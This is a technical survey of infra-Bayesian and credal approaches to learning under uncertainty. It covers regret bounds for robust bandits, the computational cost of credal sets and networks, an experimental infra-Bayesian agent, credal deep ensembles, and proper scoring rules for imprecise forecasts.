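An earlier bound for this problem grew as H²(SAT²)^(1/3), so its dependence on T was T^(2/3). One of its factors of H comes from scaling the rewards differently. On a common scale, the new bound is smaller only once T exceeds roughly S⁷A, which is 40 million episodes for ten states and four actions. The improvement to √T matters for the theory because √T is the usual rate in bandit problems, but with a few thousand episodes, the earlier result would give a better guarantee.

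The new learner also needs a lot of computation. Appel and Kosoy leave open whether a learner can achieve the √T rate for these processes in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A known polynomial-time method for learning two-player games comes close, but it requires the learner to see the opponent's action, which in a robust decision process would be the distribution the environment picked.

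A lower bound is a limit that no learner can beat. Appel and Kosoy's lower bounds are far below their upper bounds, as the following comparison shows. The comparison ignores estimation error and logarithmic factors.

| The coefficient shrinks in proportion to | Upper bound on regret | Lower bound on regret |
|---|---|---|
| ε | T^(1/2) | None from this theorem |
| ε^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | T^(1/2) |
| ε^(1/3) | T^(5/6) | T^(3/4) |

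In the second row, the best achievable regret after a million rounds could be anywhere from about 1,000 to 32,000. The theorems still establish when learning is possible. If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε, and estimation errors grow more slowly than T, regret grows as T raised to a power below 1. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε, no learner can achieve that growth rate.

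### A learner that runs in polynomial time

In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak presented a polynomial-time learner for one kind of linear robust bandit, with regret that grows as √T. This rate is optimal up to logarithmic factors, because the problem includes ordinary linear bandits as a special case. The arms and the outcomes each form a ball, the reward is linear in both, and each hypothesis consists of linear equations linking the arm to the expected outcome. As in Kosoy's linear class, the solution set of these equations must not be too close to tangent to the outcome ball.

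For example, a hypothesis might require two quantities to add up to x on average without specifying how the total is split between them. If y is the pair of quantities, the points (1, x, y) that satisfy this equation lie in a linear subspace. The learner does not need to discover the whole subspace. If the adversary always splits the total evenly, the learner never finds out that other splits were possible, but it does no worse as a result.

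The simpler version of the algorithm represents what the learner has seen by an ellipsoid, which starts out tiny. The learner works in blocks of n rounds and plays the same arm throughout a block:

1. For each arm x, it lists the expected outcomes y for which (1, x, y) lies inside the ellipsoid. If some arm has none, it plays that arm.
2. Otherwise, it plays the arm whose worst listed outcome gives the highest reward.
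3. It averages the n outcomes it observes.
4. If the average lies outside the ellipsoid, it enlarges the ellipsoid in that direction. If not, it leaves the ellipsoid unchanged.

The lists contain only outcomes similar to those the learner has already seen, so the arms look about as good as they really are or better. When the average falls inside the ellipsoid, the arm's reward matches what the learner expected to within about 1/√n a round. When it falls outside, the learner may have done badly for the whole block. But every enlargement increases the ellipsoid's volume by at least a constant factor, so the number of enlargements grows only with the logarithm of n. The total regret is about n log n + T/√n. This is smallest when n is about T^(2/3), and the regret is then also about T^(2/3). For a million rounds, this means 100 blocks of 10,000 rounds each.

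These fixed blocks waste time, because the learner finishes a block even if the first few outcomes are already far outside the ellipsoid. The faster version gives every arm a score,

min over y of [r(x, y) + λd(x, y)],

where d is a squared distance that is small in directions the learner has explored and large in others. The learner plays the arm with the highest score and ends the block as soon as n × d, calculated from the average of the n outcomes so far, reaches 1. If the average stays at d = 0.5, the block ends after two rounds, and at d = 0.01 it lasts a hundred. Each block costs about λ, plus 1/λ for every round in it. With about log T blocks, the total is λ log T + T/λ, and choosing λ = √T gives the √T rate. According to Kosoy and Pathak's disclosure, they had proved the T^(2/3) bound mostly themselves, and the AI model GPT-6 Astra improved it to √T when they gave it their notes.

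Choosing the arm is the hard part of the computation, because the learner has to find the arm that maximizes a quantity that is itself a minimum over outcomes. The ball shape lets Kosoy and Pathak turn the inner minimum into a maximum, which leaves a single maximization with a fixed number of quadratic constraints. Daniel Bienstock published a polynomial-time method for such problems in 2016.

Small changes to the problem make it NP-hard:

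- **Outcomes in a simplex.** A simplex is a triangle or its equivalent in more dimensions, and the probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes form one.
- **Arms in a polytope, such as a cube.** A 20-dimensional cube has only 40 faces but more than a million corners, any of which might be the best arm.
- **Arm-dependent coefficients.** The problem becomes hard if the numbers that multiply the outcome in the equations can change with the arm.

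In these cases, even finding the best arm for a known hypothesis is hard. Kosoy and Pathak prove this for the cube using the problem of dividing a network's points into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Each corner of the cube represents a division, and the guaranteed reward increases with the number of links between the groups. They also construct a problem in which finding the best arm for a known hypothesis is easy, but learning is still hard.

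The simplex result is the most restrictive, because many problems have a finite list of outcomes. In one of Kosoy's examples, a doctor adjusts a patient's doses each month and records which of three symptoms appear, so there are eight possible outcomes. A problem that small may still be manageable, because NP-hardness concerns how the computation needed in the worst case grows with the problem's size. But an efficient general method for long lists of outcomes is unlikely to exist.

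### Labels with more than one right answer

Set-valued hypotheses also help in prediction problems where the learner takes no actions. In *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025), Kosoy considered hypotheses that allow several labels for each case. The learner also predicts a set of labels, and it makes a mistake if the actual label is missing from its set or if the set includes a label that the true hypothesis rules out. The learner eventually sees a label that its set left out, but it may never find out that the set was too large.

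Kosoy proved that, apart from logarithmic factors, the smallest achievable number of mistakes over T rounds always stays constant, grows as √T, or grows in proportion to T, depending on the class of hypotheses. No class has an intermediate rate such as T^(2/3). Over 10,000 rounds, growth as √T means roughly 100 mistakes, and growth in proportion to T means roughly 10,000.

Alireza Pour, Farnam Mansouri and Shai Ben-David studied a related problem in 2026, in which the learner names a single label and any label in the true hypothesis's set is correct. Translation is an example, since a sentence may have many acceptable translations. Kosoy and Pathak point out that the benchmark here is the same one they use for robust bandits, a learner who knows the true hypothesis but not which permitted label the adversary will pick.

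Credal learning theory, which Caprio and colleagues developed in 2024, deals with data whose distribution may differ between training and use. When the distribution stays the same, a classical theorem covers a learner that chooses among K rules and picks one with no errors on n training examples. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, that rule's true error rate is at most (ln K + ln(1/δ))/n. For 1,000 rules, 1,000 examples and δ = 1 per cent, this bound is about 1.2 per cent. The theorem no longer applies if the distribution changes. Caprio and colleagues generalized such bounds to a credal set inferred from several training sets. Their results cover finite lists of rules, with or without a perfect rule among them, and infinite classes of rules.

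An error rate is an expected value, so a rule's error rate over a credal set is highest at one of the set's extreme points. A rule that is accurate at every extreme point is therefore accurate across the whole set. For example, if a hospital trains a diagnostic rule on data from five cities and the rule is accurate in each city, it is also accurate for any mixture of those five populations. A sixth city's population may lie outside the set, in which case the guarantee doesn't apply.

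### Infra-regret

In a robust bandit, the learner faces the same choice every round. Laws also cover environments in which an action has lasting effects. Infra-regret extends maximin regret to them. If Lᵢ(π) is the lowest expected utility of policy π under law i, the infra-regret of π under that law is

Rᵢ(π) = max over π′ of Lᵢ(π′) − Lᵢ(π).

If a law contains a single environment, this is ordinary regret. For a robust bandit, it is the maximin regret against the worst adversary, because the best guarantee over T rounds is T times the best guarantee for one round.

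A class of laws is learnable if there are policies whose infra-regret approaches zero under every law in the class as the agent becomes more patient. As *Performance guarantees* explains, the Bayesian result about learnable classes also holds for classes of laws. If a learnable class is countable and a prior gives each law in it a positive weight wᵢ, an agent that maximizes w₁L₁(π) + w₂L₂(π) + … learns the class.

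The Bayesian proof also works here because the best guarantee under each law does not depend on the agent's policy. Maximizing this sum therefore minimizes the average infra-regret.

Small weights and irreversible mistakes limit this result just as they limit the Bayesian one. But here the true environment does not need to be in the class, as long as one of the laws is true of it.

### What the guarantees are worth

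Maximin regret is a weak standard, because its benchmark is calculated for the worst case that the hypothesis allows. Suppose the learner relies on the hypothesis that the chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.8, and refuses all of the 70-cent bets in 1,000 tosses. Its maximin regret is zero, even though it might have made a lot of money by accepting them.

| Chance of heads | Maximin benchmark | Best single act in hindsight | Best policy with full knowledge |
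|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Always 0.8 | $0 | $100 | $100 |
| Alternately 0.8 and 0.4 | $0 | $0 | $50 |

A vaguer hypothesis guarantees even less. The hypothesis that anything may happen is true of every environment, but its value is only the highest worst-case payoff among the arms, which a learner can achieve without learning anything.

Appel and Kosoy reply that several hypotheses can be true at once, and that a learner with low regret on the whole class does nearly as well as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. Suppose the bets on the fair coin cost 45 cents. Under "between 0.4 and 0.8", buying has a lower expectation of −5 cents, so the value is zero. If the class also contains "exactly 0.5 every time", that hypothesis is true too, and its value is 5 cents a round. A learner with low regret on both must therefore earn nearly 5 cents a round in the long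 run, and the vague hypothesis remains as a fallback in case the precise one fails.

The reply works only if someone has included the favourable hypothesis. Because of the logarithm in the prediction-market bound, adding more hypotheses loosens the bound only slightly, at least for estimation. But in the alternating case, no hypothesis about a single toss can capture the pattern. The modeller would have to treat each pair of tosses as one episode, and might not think to do so.

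Low hindsight regret would be a better guarantee for these bets. It means that the learner earns nearly as much as the best single act would have earned against the adversary's actual choices. The guarantee doesn't require any of the learner's hypotheses to be true, and a learner that meets it would eventually earn most of what can be earned by betting on a coin with a constant chance of 0.8. David Matolcsi's 2023 complaint that infra-Bayesianism had few proven advantages over older models is therefore hard to answer for repeated choices among a few acts.

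The comparison between hindsight regret and maximin regret changes in larger problems. Appel and Kosoy cite a family of robust decision processes in which hindsight regret must grow exponentially with the length of an episode, whereas their bound for maximin regret grows only in proportion to that length. Hindsight regret can also be misleading when the environment reacts. For a fixed traffic-light setting, it uses the waiting times that setting would have produced given how each day actually began, even though drivers would have formed different habits if the city had used that setting all along. A maximin guarantee covers such reactions as long as they stay within the credal set.

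Agnostic learning, which generalizes hindsight regret, makes no assumption about the environment and compares the learner with the best policy in a chosen class. Kosoy and Pathak consider such guarantees hard to obtain outside supervised learning, where the learner sees the right answers. In bandit problems, the regret grows with the square root of the number of policies. With a million policies, the bound falls below the largest possible loss only after about a million rounds. In reinforcement learning, the agnostic problem usually requires an unmanageable amount of data.

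A robust learner avoids these obstacles, but at least one of its hypotheses must be true. Using sets makes this requirement easier to meet, but a set that is too narrow gives no protection. If the learner's only hypothesis were that the chance of heads is between 0.75 and 0.9, it would buy every 70-cent bet on the fair coin and lose an average of 20 cents a round, just as the Bayesian did.

The bounds are also more informative about how regret grows than about how large it is. Kosoy and Pathak give an explicit formula for their √T learner. With two-dimensional arms and outcomes, rewards between −1 and 1, and the most favourable angle between the equations and the outcome ball, the formula gives a bound of about 260 million after a million rounds, even though no learner could lose more than 2 million in that time. The constants in such proofs are usually far from tight, so the algorithm may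 perform much better than the bound, but the theorem does not prove this.

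## Computing cost and measured performance

To find an act's expected value under a Bayesian mixture, an agent computes a sum, but to find its lower expectation over a set of distributions, the agent has to solve an optimization problem. With 1,000 hypotheses and 20 outcomes, the agent computes the mixture by summing 20,000 products, then sums another 20 for each act. If the hypotheses form a continuum, the sum over them becomes an integral, which often has no exact formula, so the agent has to approximate it by sampling.

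Finding the lowest expected value over a set of distributions is sometimes no harder than computing the expected value under a single distribution. For a contamination set, the agent only has to combine the expected value under the central distribution with the worst payoff. The amount of computation depends on the shape of the credal set, especially on whether unknown probabilities are multiplied together.

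### Linear programs and corners

A credal set defined by finitely many linear constraints, such as bounds on the probabilities of events, is a polytope. An act's expected value is linear in the probabilities, so it reaches its minimum at at least one corner of the polytope. If there are few corners, an agent can find the minimum by checking them all. The set for the three-colour urn has only two corners, one where the urn contains no black balls and one where it contains sixty.

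The number of corners can grow quickly. Suppose one of 20 horses will win a race, and the agent knows only that no horse has more than a 10 per cent chance. At each corner, ten horses have a 10 per cent chance and the rest have none, so there are 184,756 corners. The agent can find the lower expectation of a bet without listing them, by averaging the ten lowest payoffs, because the worst case gives each of those ten horses a 10 per cent chance. Other linear programs may have no such shortcut, but standard algorithms solve them in polynomial time from the list of limits, without visiting every corner.

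Updating a set of distributions takes more work than updating a single prior. A Bayesian divides once by the probability of the evidence E, but an agent using the generalized Bayes rule must find the lowest value of a ratio over the whole set. If the lower probability of E is above zero, that value is the price α at which buying the gamble f has a lower expectation of zero, given that the deal is called off unless E happens. In the urn example, a $1 bet on red at price α has a lower expectation of 1/3 − α after the agent hears "not yellow", so α is 1/3. In general, the agent can solve one linear program for each guess at α and halve the range of possible values each time. Ten guesses narrow the range by a factor of about a thousand.

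### Credal networks

Twenty yes-or-no variables have 1,048,576 joint outcomes, too many for anyone to assign a probability to each. A Bayesian network requires fewer probabilities. It has arrows from each variable to those that depend directly on it, and a small table of conditional probabilities for each variable. If no variable has more than two arrows pointing to it, 80 probabilities are enough.

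A credal network stores a credal set in place of each distribution in these tables. The usual version assumes "strong independence": the agent takes every possible selection of one distribution from each set, multiplies the distributions in each selection as in a Bayesian network, and takes the convex hull of the results. Unknown probabilities multiply one another, so the problem is no longer a linear program. *Inference with Separately Specified Sets of Probabilities in Credal Networks* (2013) describes it as a demanding non-linear optimization. The minimum still occurs at some combination of the sets' corners, but a chain of 20 yes-or-no variables has 39 separate probability ranges, and their endpoints can combine in about 550 billion ways.

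The agent can take a shortcut with this chain by calculating the range for one variable at a time. Suppose a supplier will be late with probability 0.2 to 0.4. The building will be late with probability 0.7 to 0.9 if the supplier is, and 0.1 to 0.3 otherwise. The lowest chance that the building is late is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.22, and the highest is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54. The agent needs only this range to calculate the next variable's range, so it can work through the whole chain in 19 steps.

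The shortcut works because the credal set of a yes-or-no variable has only two ends. *Propositional and Relational Bayesian Networks Associated with Imprecise and Qualitative Probabilistic Assesments* (2012) notes that polynomial algorithms exist for such variables in any polytree, a network with at most one path between any two variables. But a variable with three values can have a set with many corners. *On the Complexity of Strong and Epistemic Credal Networks* (2013) proves that inference is then NP-hard even in trees, except that a polynomial method exists for predicting the future of a chain of hidden states that each produce an observation.

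Inference in Bayesian networks is also NP-hard in general, but it is fast in trees and in networks that resemble them. Running time grows exponentially only with the treewidth, a measure of how far a network is from being a tree. *CREPO* (2021) explains that the same procedure in a credal network has to treat every combination of elements from the sets separately, so a low treewidth doesn't guarantee a fast answer. *Inference in Polytrees with Sets of Probabilities* (2012) reports that even networks with a few nodes can be too hard to solve exactly. An approximate search that misses the worst combination overstates the lower probability, which makes the agent less cautious than it intended to be.

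An agent with a prior over the same unknown probabilities avoids most of this work. *Assessment, Criticism and Improvement of Imprecise Subjective Probabilities* (2013) cites a result by David Spiegelhalter and Steffen Lauritzen that, for a single case, the agent can replace each uncertain probability with its mean. If the means in the building example are 0.3, 0.8 and 0.2, the chance of a late building is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. This calculation requires the agent to treat the unknown probabilities as independent of one another. The credal network does not require this assumption, but it takes more computation because it involves searching for the worst combination.

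### An infra-Bayesian agent in code

In the workshop paper *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) presented what they describe as the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. The learner handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no lasting state, such as bandits.

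An infradistribution contains infinitely many a-measures, but the program stores only the extremal ones, the corners that can determine a lowest value. The infra-Bayesian update maps straight lines to straight lines, so it creates no new corners and the stored list doesn't grow as evidence arrives. Combining hypotheses can still lengthen the list. If three laws have four corners each, averaging them with a prior can produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 corners, while taking the worst case over them needs only 12.

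The program also compresses the agent's history. A hundred pulls of an arm with two outcomes, reward or no reward, can produce 2^100 different sequences, but the program records only the number of pulls and the number of rewards. These counts are enough because the rounds are independent under each hypothesis. To choose an action, the agent compares a finite list of candidate policies and follows the one with the highest lower expectation.

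To check their code, Aryal and colleagues gave the infra-Bayesian agent a single a-measure containing the same hypotheses and weights as an ordinary Bayesian agent. The infra-Bayesian update should reduce to Bayes' rule in this case, and the two agents' results matched exactly in four two-armed bandits run with the same random numbers.

### The interval bandit

The next experiment used two arms whose chances of giving a reward of 1 could change every round. The first arm's chance was always between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second's between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4 a round. Its regret against an agent that knows the chances is at most 0.3 a round, reached when the first arm's chance is 0.7 and the second's is 0.4. An agent that always pulls the first arm can have a regret of 0.5 a round, when the chances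 are 0.3 and 0.8.

Each Bayesian agent in this comparison had a prior that put all its weight on one corner of the permitted range, so some of them were certain that the first arm was better. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a uniform prior over the range would also have chosen the second arm, but they argue that the ranges alone do not determine which prior a Bayesian should use. That is true, but the result is little evidence of how a sensible Bayesian would perform.

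The infra-Bayesian agent also keeps pulling the second arm however high the first arm's payoff is. Aryal and colleagues defend this by arguing that an adversary could make the first arm look attractive and then lower its payoff. The Exp3 algorithm can also handle such an adversary. If the adversary sets the chances before each pull, Exp3 falls short of the better arm by about 0.014 a round over 10,000 rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. Exp3 would therefore come close to the guarantee of 0.4 and could also benefit if the first arm's payoff stayed at 0.7.

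### The trap bandit

In the trap bandit, one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world, there is nothing else to learn. In a risky world, the arm with the higher chance of reward sometimes causes a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had the same prior as the Bayesian agents over which arm was better, but assumed the worst about whether the world was safe or risky. The Bayesian agents assigned probabilities to the two kinds of world, and either chose greedily or used Thompson sampling.

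| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior probability of a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
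| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent performed as well as the Bayesian agent with the right prior and far better than the one with a badly wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, however, its median regret was about a hundred times that of the greedy Bayesian agent.

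These figures fit runs of 100 rounds in which each pull of the trapped arm has a 1 per cent chance of disaster. Such a pull loses an expected 10 and gains 0.4, for a regret of 9.6. This means that in a typical risky world, the infra-Bayesian agent pulled the trapped arm once and then avoided it. In a safe world, each choice of the worse arm adds 0.4 to the regret. A regret of 39.6 therefore means that the agent chose that arm 99 times out of 100, because it assumed that the better arm was trapped.

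A Bayesian can also avoid the trap without an accurate prior. Suppose it has worked out which arm gives a reward more often, and it assigns probability r to being in a risky world. Its expected reward per round is then 0.7 − 10r from that arm and 0.3 from the other, so a greedy Bayesian prefers the other arm whenever r is above 4 per cent. A prior of 10 or 50 per cent would therefore have protected it in the risky worlds, and it would have lost about as much reward in the safe ones as the infra-Bayesian agent did. The Bayesian in the experiment failed because it gave risky worlds a probability of only 1 per cent, when 99 per cent of the worlds were risky.

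### Newcomb's problem and the title's claim

In Aryal and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the open box holds $1 and the closed box holds $10 or nothing. If the predictor is right with probability a, taking one box earns an average of 10a dollars and taking both earns 11 − 10a, so one box is better when a is above 0.55. The agent chose correctly on both sides of that threshold. But the experimenters had given it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. Any program that compared whole policies using the same model would have made the same choices. Aryal and colleagues note that evidential decision theory, which treats a choice as evidence about the prediction, also recommends one box.

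The title claims that infra-Bayesian agents outperform classical reinforcement learning for worst-case robustness. The experiments support this only against Bayesian agents with poorly chosen priors, and they did not include Exp3 or existing methods for robust decision processes. The regret also grew linearly with the number of rounds. In the interval bandit, this is partly because the benchmark uses the true chances. The agent's maximin regret there is at most zero, because it always earns at least the guaranteed 0.4 on average. The project's more solid result is that the infra-Bayesian update can run without listing every possible history, at least when the hypotheses are few and simple.

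### The same neural networks, two summaries

Larger tests come from machine learning. A Bayesian neural network starts with a prior over its weights and ideally averages its predictions over the posterior. The exact average is too hard to compute, so it is approximated by sampling several settings of the weights and averaging their predictions. A deep ensemble gets a similar result by averaging the predictions of several networks trained from different random starting points. In both cases, one can also build a credal set from the separate predictions.

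Suppose three networks look at the same photograph.

| | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| First network | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Second network | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Third network | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Range | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.3 |

The simplest credal set contains every distribution that stays within the three ranges. It is wider than the convex hull of the predictions. For example, it contains (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), which is not a weighted average of the three networks' predictions. But the lower probability of an event then has a simple formula. It is the larger of two numbers: the sum of the lower bounds inside the event, and 1 minus the sum of the upper bounds outside it. For "dog or fox", these are 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 and 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, so the lower probability is 0.3.

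A credal classifier can use such a set to return several labels when the evidence doesn't favour one. Here it returns only "cat", because cat's lowest probability is above the highest for either alternative. If a fourth network predicted (0.35, 0.55, 0.1), the ranges for cat and dog would overlap, and under maximality the classifier would return both. Averaging the four networks would still make cat the most probable label, at 54 per cent.

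Most comparisons of the two approaches use differently trained networks, so a gain may come from the training rather than the use of a set. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, avoided this by giving both approaches the same predictions. One version weighted the predictions equally, as an approximate Bayesian would, and the other turned them into ranges. They used six kinds of network, including Bayesian networks and deep ensembles, and trained each kind ten times in each setting. The main image datasets were CIFAR10 (a standard collection of small photographs), Camelyon17 (tissue slides from five Dutch medical centres) and SeaShip (ship photographs).

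Nobody knows the correct amount of uncertainty for a photograph, so the study tested whether the uncertainty estimates were useful in two tasks. In selective prediction, the classifier sets aside its most uncertain cases, and the score is its accuracy on the rest, averaged over different rejection rates. In detecting unfamiliar images, the score is the chance that an unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a familiar one, so random guessing scores 0.5. The study compared three measures of uncertainty for each approach.

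| Test | Best measure, equal weights | Best measure, ranges | Worst of all six measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective prediction, CIFAR10 | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.976 |
| Selective prediction, Camelyon17, new centres | 0.968 | 0.968 | 0.961 |
| Selective prediction, SeaShip | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.985 |
| Unfamiliar images, CIFAR10 against house numbers | 0.817 | 0.830 | 0.766 |
| Unfamiliar images, CIFAR10 against clothing | 0.873 | 0.880 | 0.847 |
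| Unfamiliar images, SeaShip against corrupted photographs | 0.851 | 0.856 | 0.793 |

The two approaches were almost equal at selective prediction, with a slight statistical advantage for equal weights. Ranges were somewhat better at detecting unfamiliar images. But the choice of measure mattered more than the choice between equal weights and ranges. On the house numbers, the best and worst measures differed by 0.051 for ranges and 0.052 for equal weights, while the best measures of the two approaches differed by 0.013.

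For equal weights, the best measure was a distance that measures how far the predictions spread around a central one. For ranges, the worst measure was usually the difference between the highest and lowest entropy in the set, although it is widely used. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. According to Wang and colleagues, this difference is the same for any set that contains both the even distribution and one that gives a single outcome all the probability, whatever the set's shape.

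The best measure for ranges, the generalized Hartley measure, is slow to compute because it involves every subset of the labels. The number of subsets grows from 1,024 for ten labels to more than 10^30 for a hundred. Researchers have since proposed another measure with a bound that can be computed in time proportional to the number of labels, but it did less well in most of these tests.

### Networks trained to produce sets

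Other methods train the networks themselves to produce sets. In a credal deep ensemble, each network outputs a range of probabilities for every label, and the ensemble combines the ranges. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) reports that these ensembles had lower calibration error than ordinary ensembles and Bayesian networks, and were better at detecting unfamiliar images. The tests covered three network designs and included corrupted CIFAR10 images. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) reports that credal ensembles performed comparably to standard ensembles on familiar data. Some of the gains may come from the credal networks' different training objective, which was designed to protect against changes in the data.

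The credal wrapper is closer to a like-for-like test because it builds ranges from an ordinary ensemble's predictions. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) says that the wrapper can substantially improve the ensemble's uncertainty estimates. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the improvement depends heavily on which measures one compares.

Training with a set can also take a lot of computation. Caprio, Dutta and colleagues (2023), in *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning*, represent infinitely many priors and likelihoods by the corners of a set, and train a Bayesian neural network for each pair of corners. *CreINNs* (2024) reports that this takes about as much computation as an ensemble of Bayesian networks, and describes that as a serious obstacle to widespread use. To reproduce the method for comparison, *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration*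 (2026) trained each network with a different prior, drawing the prior means between −1 and 1 and the standard deviations between 0.1 and 2, limits that also have to be justified.

An agent that already has an ensemble of networks can build a probability range for each label with a few comparisons. Both the average and the ranges depend on real differences between the networks. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* cites work by Kirsch showing that networks in large models can implicitly share so much that many behave like a few. When this happens, their predictions agree and the ranges are too narrow.

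### Scoring a forecast that is a set

To compare forecasters directly, one needs a score that rewards honesty. The Brier score gives a forecast of q a penalty of (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't. If the forecaster's real probability is p, the expected penalty is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is lowest only when q = p. A score with this property is strictly proper.

Forecasts from a set of distributions are harder to score than those from a single distribution. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) proposes a simple calibration test, in which the number of events should fall between the sum of the lower forecasts and the sum of the upper ones. Someone who forecasts a 20 to 30 per cent chance of rain on each of 100 days passes if it rains on 20 to 30 of them. Forecasting "0 to 100 per cent" every day always passes, so the test needs to be combined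 with a measure that rewards useful forecasts.

In 2012, Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved that no continuous, real-valued score is strictly proper for lower and upper probabilities. In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025), Singh, Chau and Muandet prove a related result about scores that give an honest report at least as good an expected score as any other report, under every member of the forecaster's set. If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is exactly 0.3, reporting 0.3 must do at least as well as reporting "0 to 1". If the forecaster's set is the whole range, reporting "0 to 1" must do at least as well as reporting 0.3, even under the member that puts the chance at 0.3. The two reports must therefore have the same expected score when the chance is 0.3. The same argument works for every other probability, so a precise forecast can never score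 higher than a completely vague one. Singh and colleagues conclude that such a score must ignore the forecast altogether.

*The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences* (Schoenfield, 2017) draws a philosophical conclusion from a similar problem. An agent who knows only that a coin's chance of heads is between 0.05 and 0.95 could adopt that whole interval as their belief, or a precise belief of 1/2. If the accuracy of a precise belief is 1 minus its Brier penalty, a belief of 1/2 scores 0.75 whichever side lands up. If the interval scored more than 0.75 either way, it would always beat the belief of 1/2, and if it scored less either way, it would always lose. But defenders of credal sets hold that some evidence calls for the interval and other evidence for 1/2, so neither should be certain to do better. The interval must therefore also score exactly 0.75.

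Schoenfield proves that every credal set for the coin has such a precise rival under any numerical measure that meets a few conditions. So if all rules of rational belief come from the pursuit of accuracy, they cannot require the agent to hold a set. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler argue similarly against James Joyce, who defends both credal sets and the idea that accuracy makes beliefs rational. A defender of credal sets can give up that idea and say that a set should match the evidence or lead to good decisions. The defender can also change how the agent compares accuracies, but according to *Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence*, only some combinations of measure and decision rule recommend imprecision.

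The tie also causes a problem for anyone who permits sets without requiring them. If an interval and a belief of 1/2 are always equally accurate, an agent interested only in accuracy could switch between them arbitrarily. Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield, in *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily*, propose a different way to assess accuracy. On their account, moving from a set to a precise belief without new evidence can be rational, but the reverse never is.

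### Scores based on decisions

In *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, Fröhlich and Williamson (2024) score a forecast by how well it serves a user who acts on it using the maximin rule. The score is the user's worst expected result over the set of distributions that actually produce the data. No other report scores better than that set.

The earlier choice between three acts shows when a set does better. Act A pays $10 if an event happens, act B pays $4 for certain, and act C pays $9 if the event doesn't happen. A user who hears that the probability is between 0.3 and 0.6 chooses B and receives $4. Any single probability would lead them to A or C, whose worst expected payoffs over that range are $3 and $3.60. If the true range were 0.3 to 0.45, a forecast of 0.4 would lead to C, and so would the full range. Fröhlich and Williamson prove that for any fixed decision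 problem, some sets do no better than a suitable single distribution, so the score is not strictly proper. They also prove that for any rival forecast, the true set does strictly better in some decision problem. This is a good reason to report a set when the forecaster doesn't know how people will use the forecast.

Fröhlich and Williamson define calibration by analogy with insurance. The forecaster insures the user against losses from following its advice, at a price equal to the worst expected loss under its own forecast. The forecaster is calibrated if, in the worst case, the price exactly covers the losses in the long run. Good scores and good calibration go together for precise forecasts, but Fröhlich and Williamson show that when forecasts are sets of distributions, the forecast with the best score can lead to a price that is too low.

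Singh and colleagues object that this approach covers only pessimistic users. In their scheme, the user tells the forecaster the rule for turning a set of distributions into a decision, such as averaging or taking the worst case, and pays the forecaster a share of the resulting benefit. Honest reporting is then optimal, but under any fixed rule that respects preferences shared by every distribution in the set, some dishonest reports can do equally well. They solve this by having the user choose the rule at random after receiving the forecast.

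Suppose the forecaster's range for the probability of rain is 0.6 to 0.8. The user draws a random weight w between 0 and 1, combines the two reported ends into a single probability, (1 − w) × lower + w × upper, and scores it with the Brier penalty. If the forecaster combines the ends of its own range with the same weight, it expects the lowest penalty when the reported ends give the same probability. Since any weight might be drawn, the forecaster has to report both ends truthfully to minimize its expected penalty, so the score is strictly proper.

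This holds only if the forecaster evaluates its own uncertainty with the user's weights. A forecaster that follows the maximin rule would do better by reporting the single value 0.6, because its worst expected penalty would be 0.24 instead of about 0.253 for the honest range. The random score therefore gets a forecaster to report its set honestly only if the forecaster is willing to average over that set.
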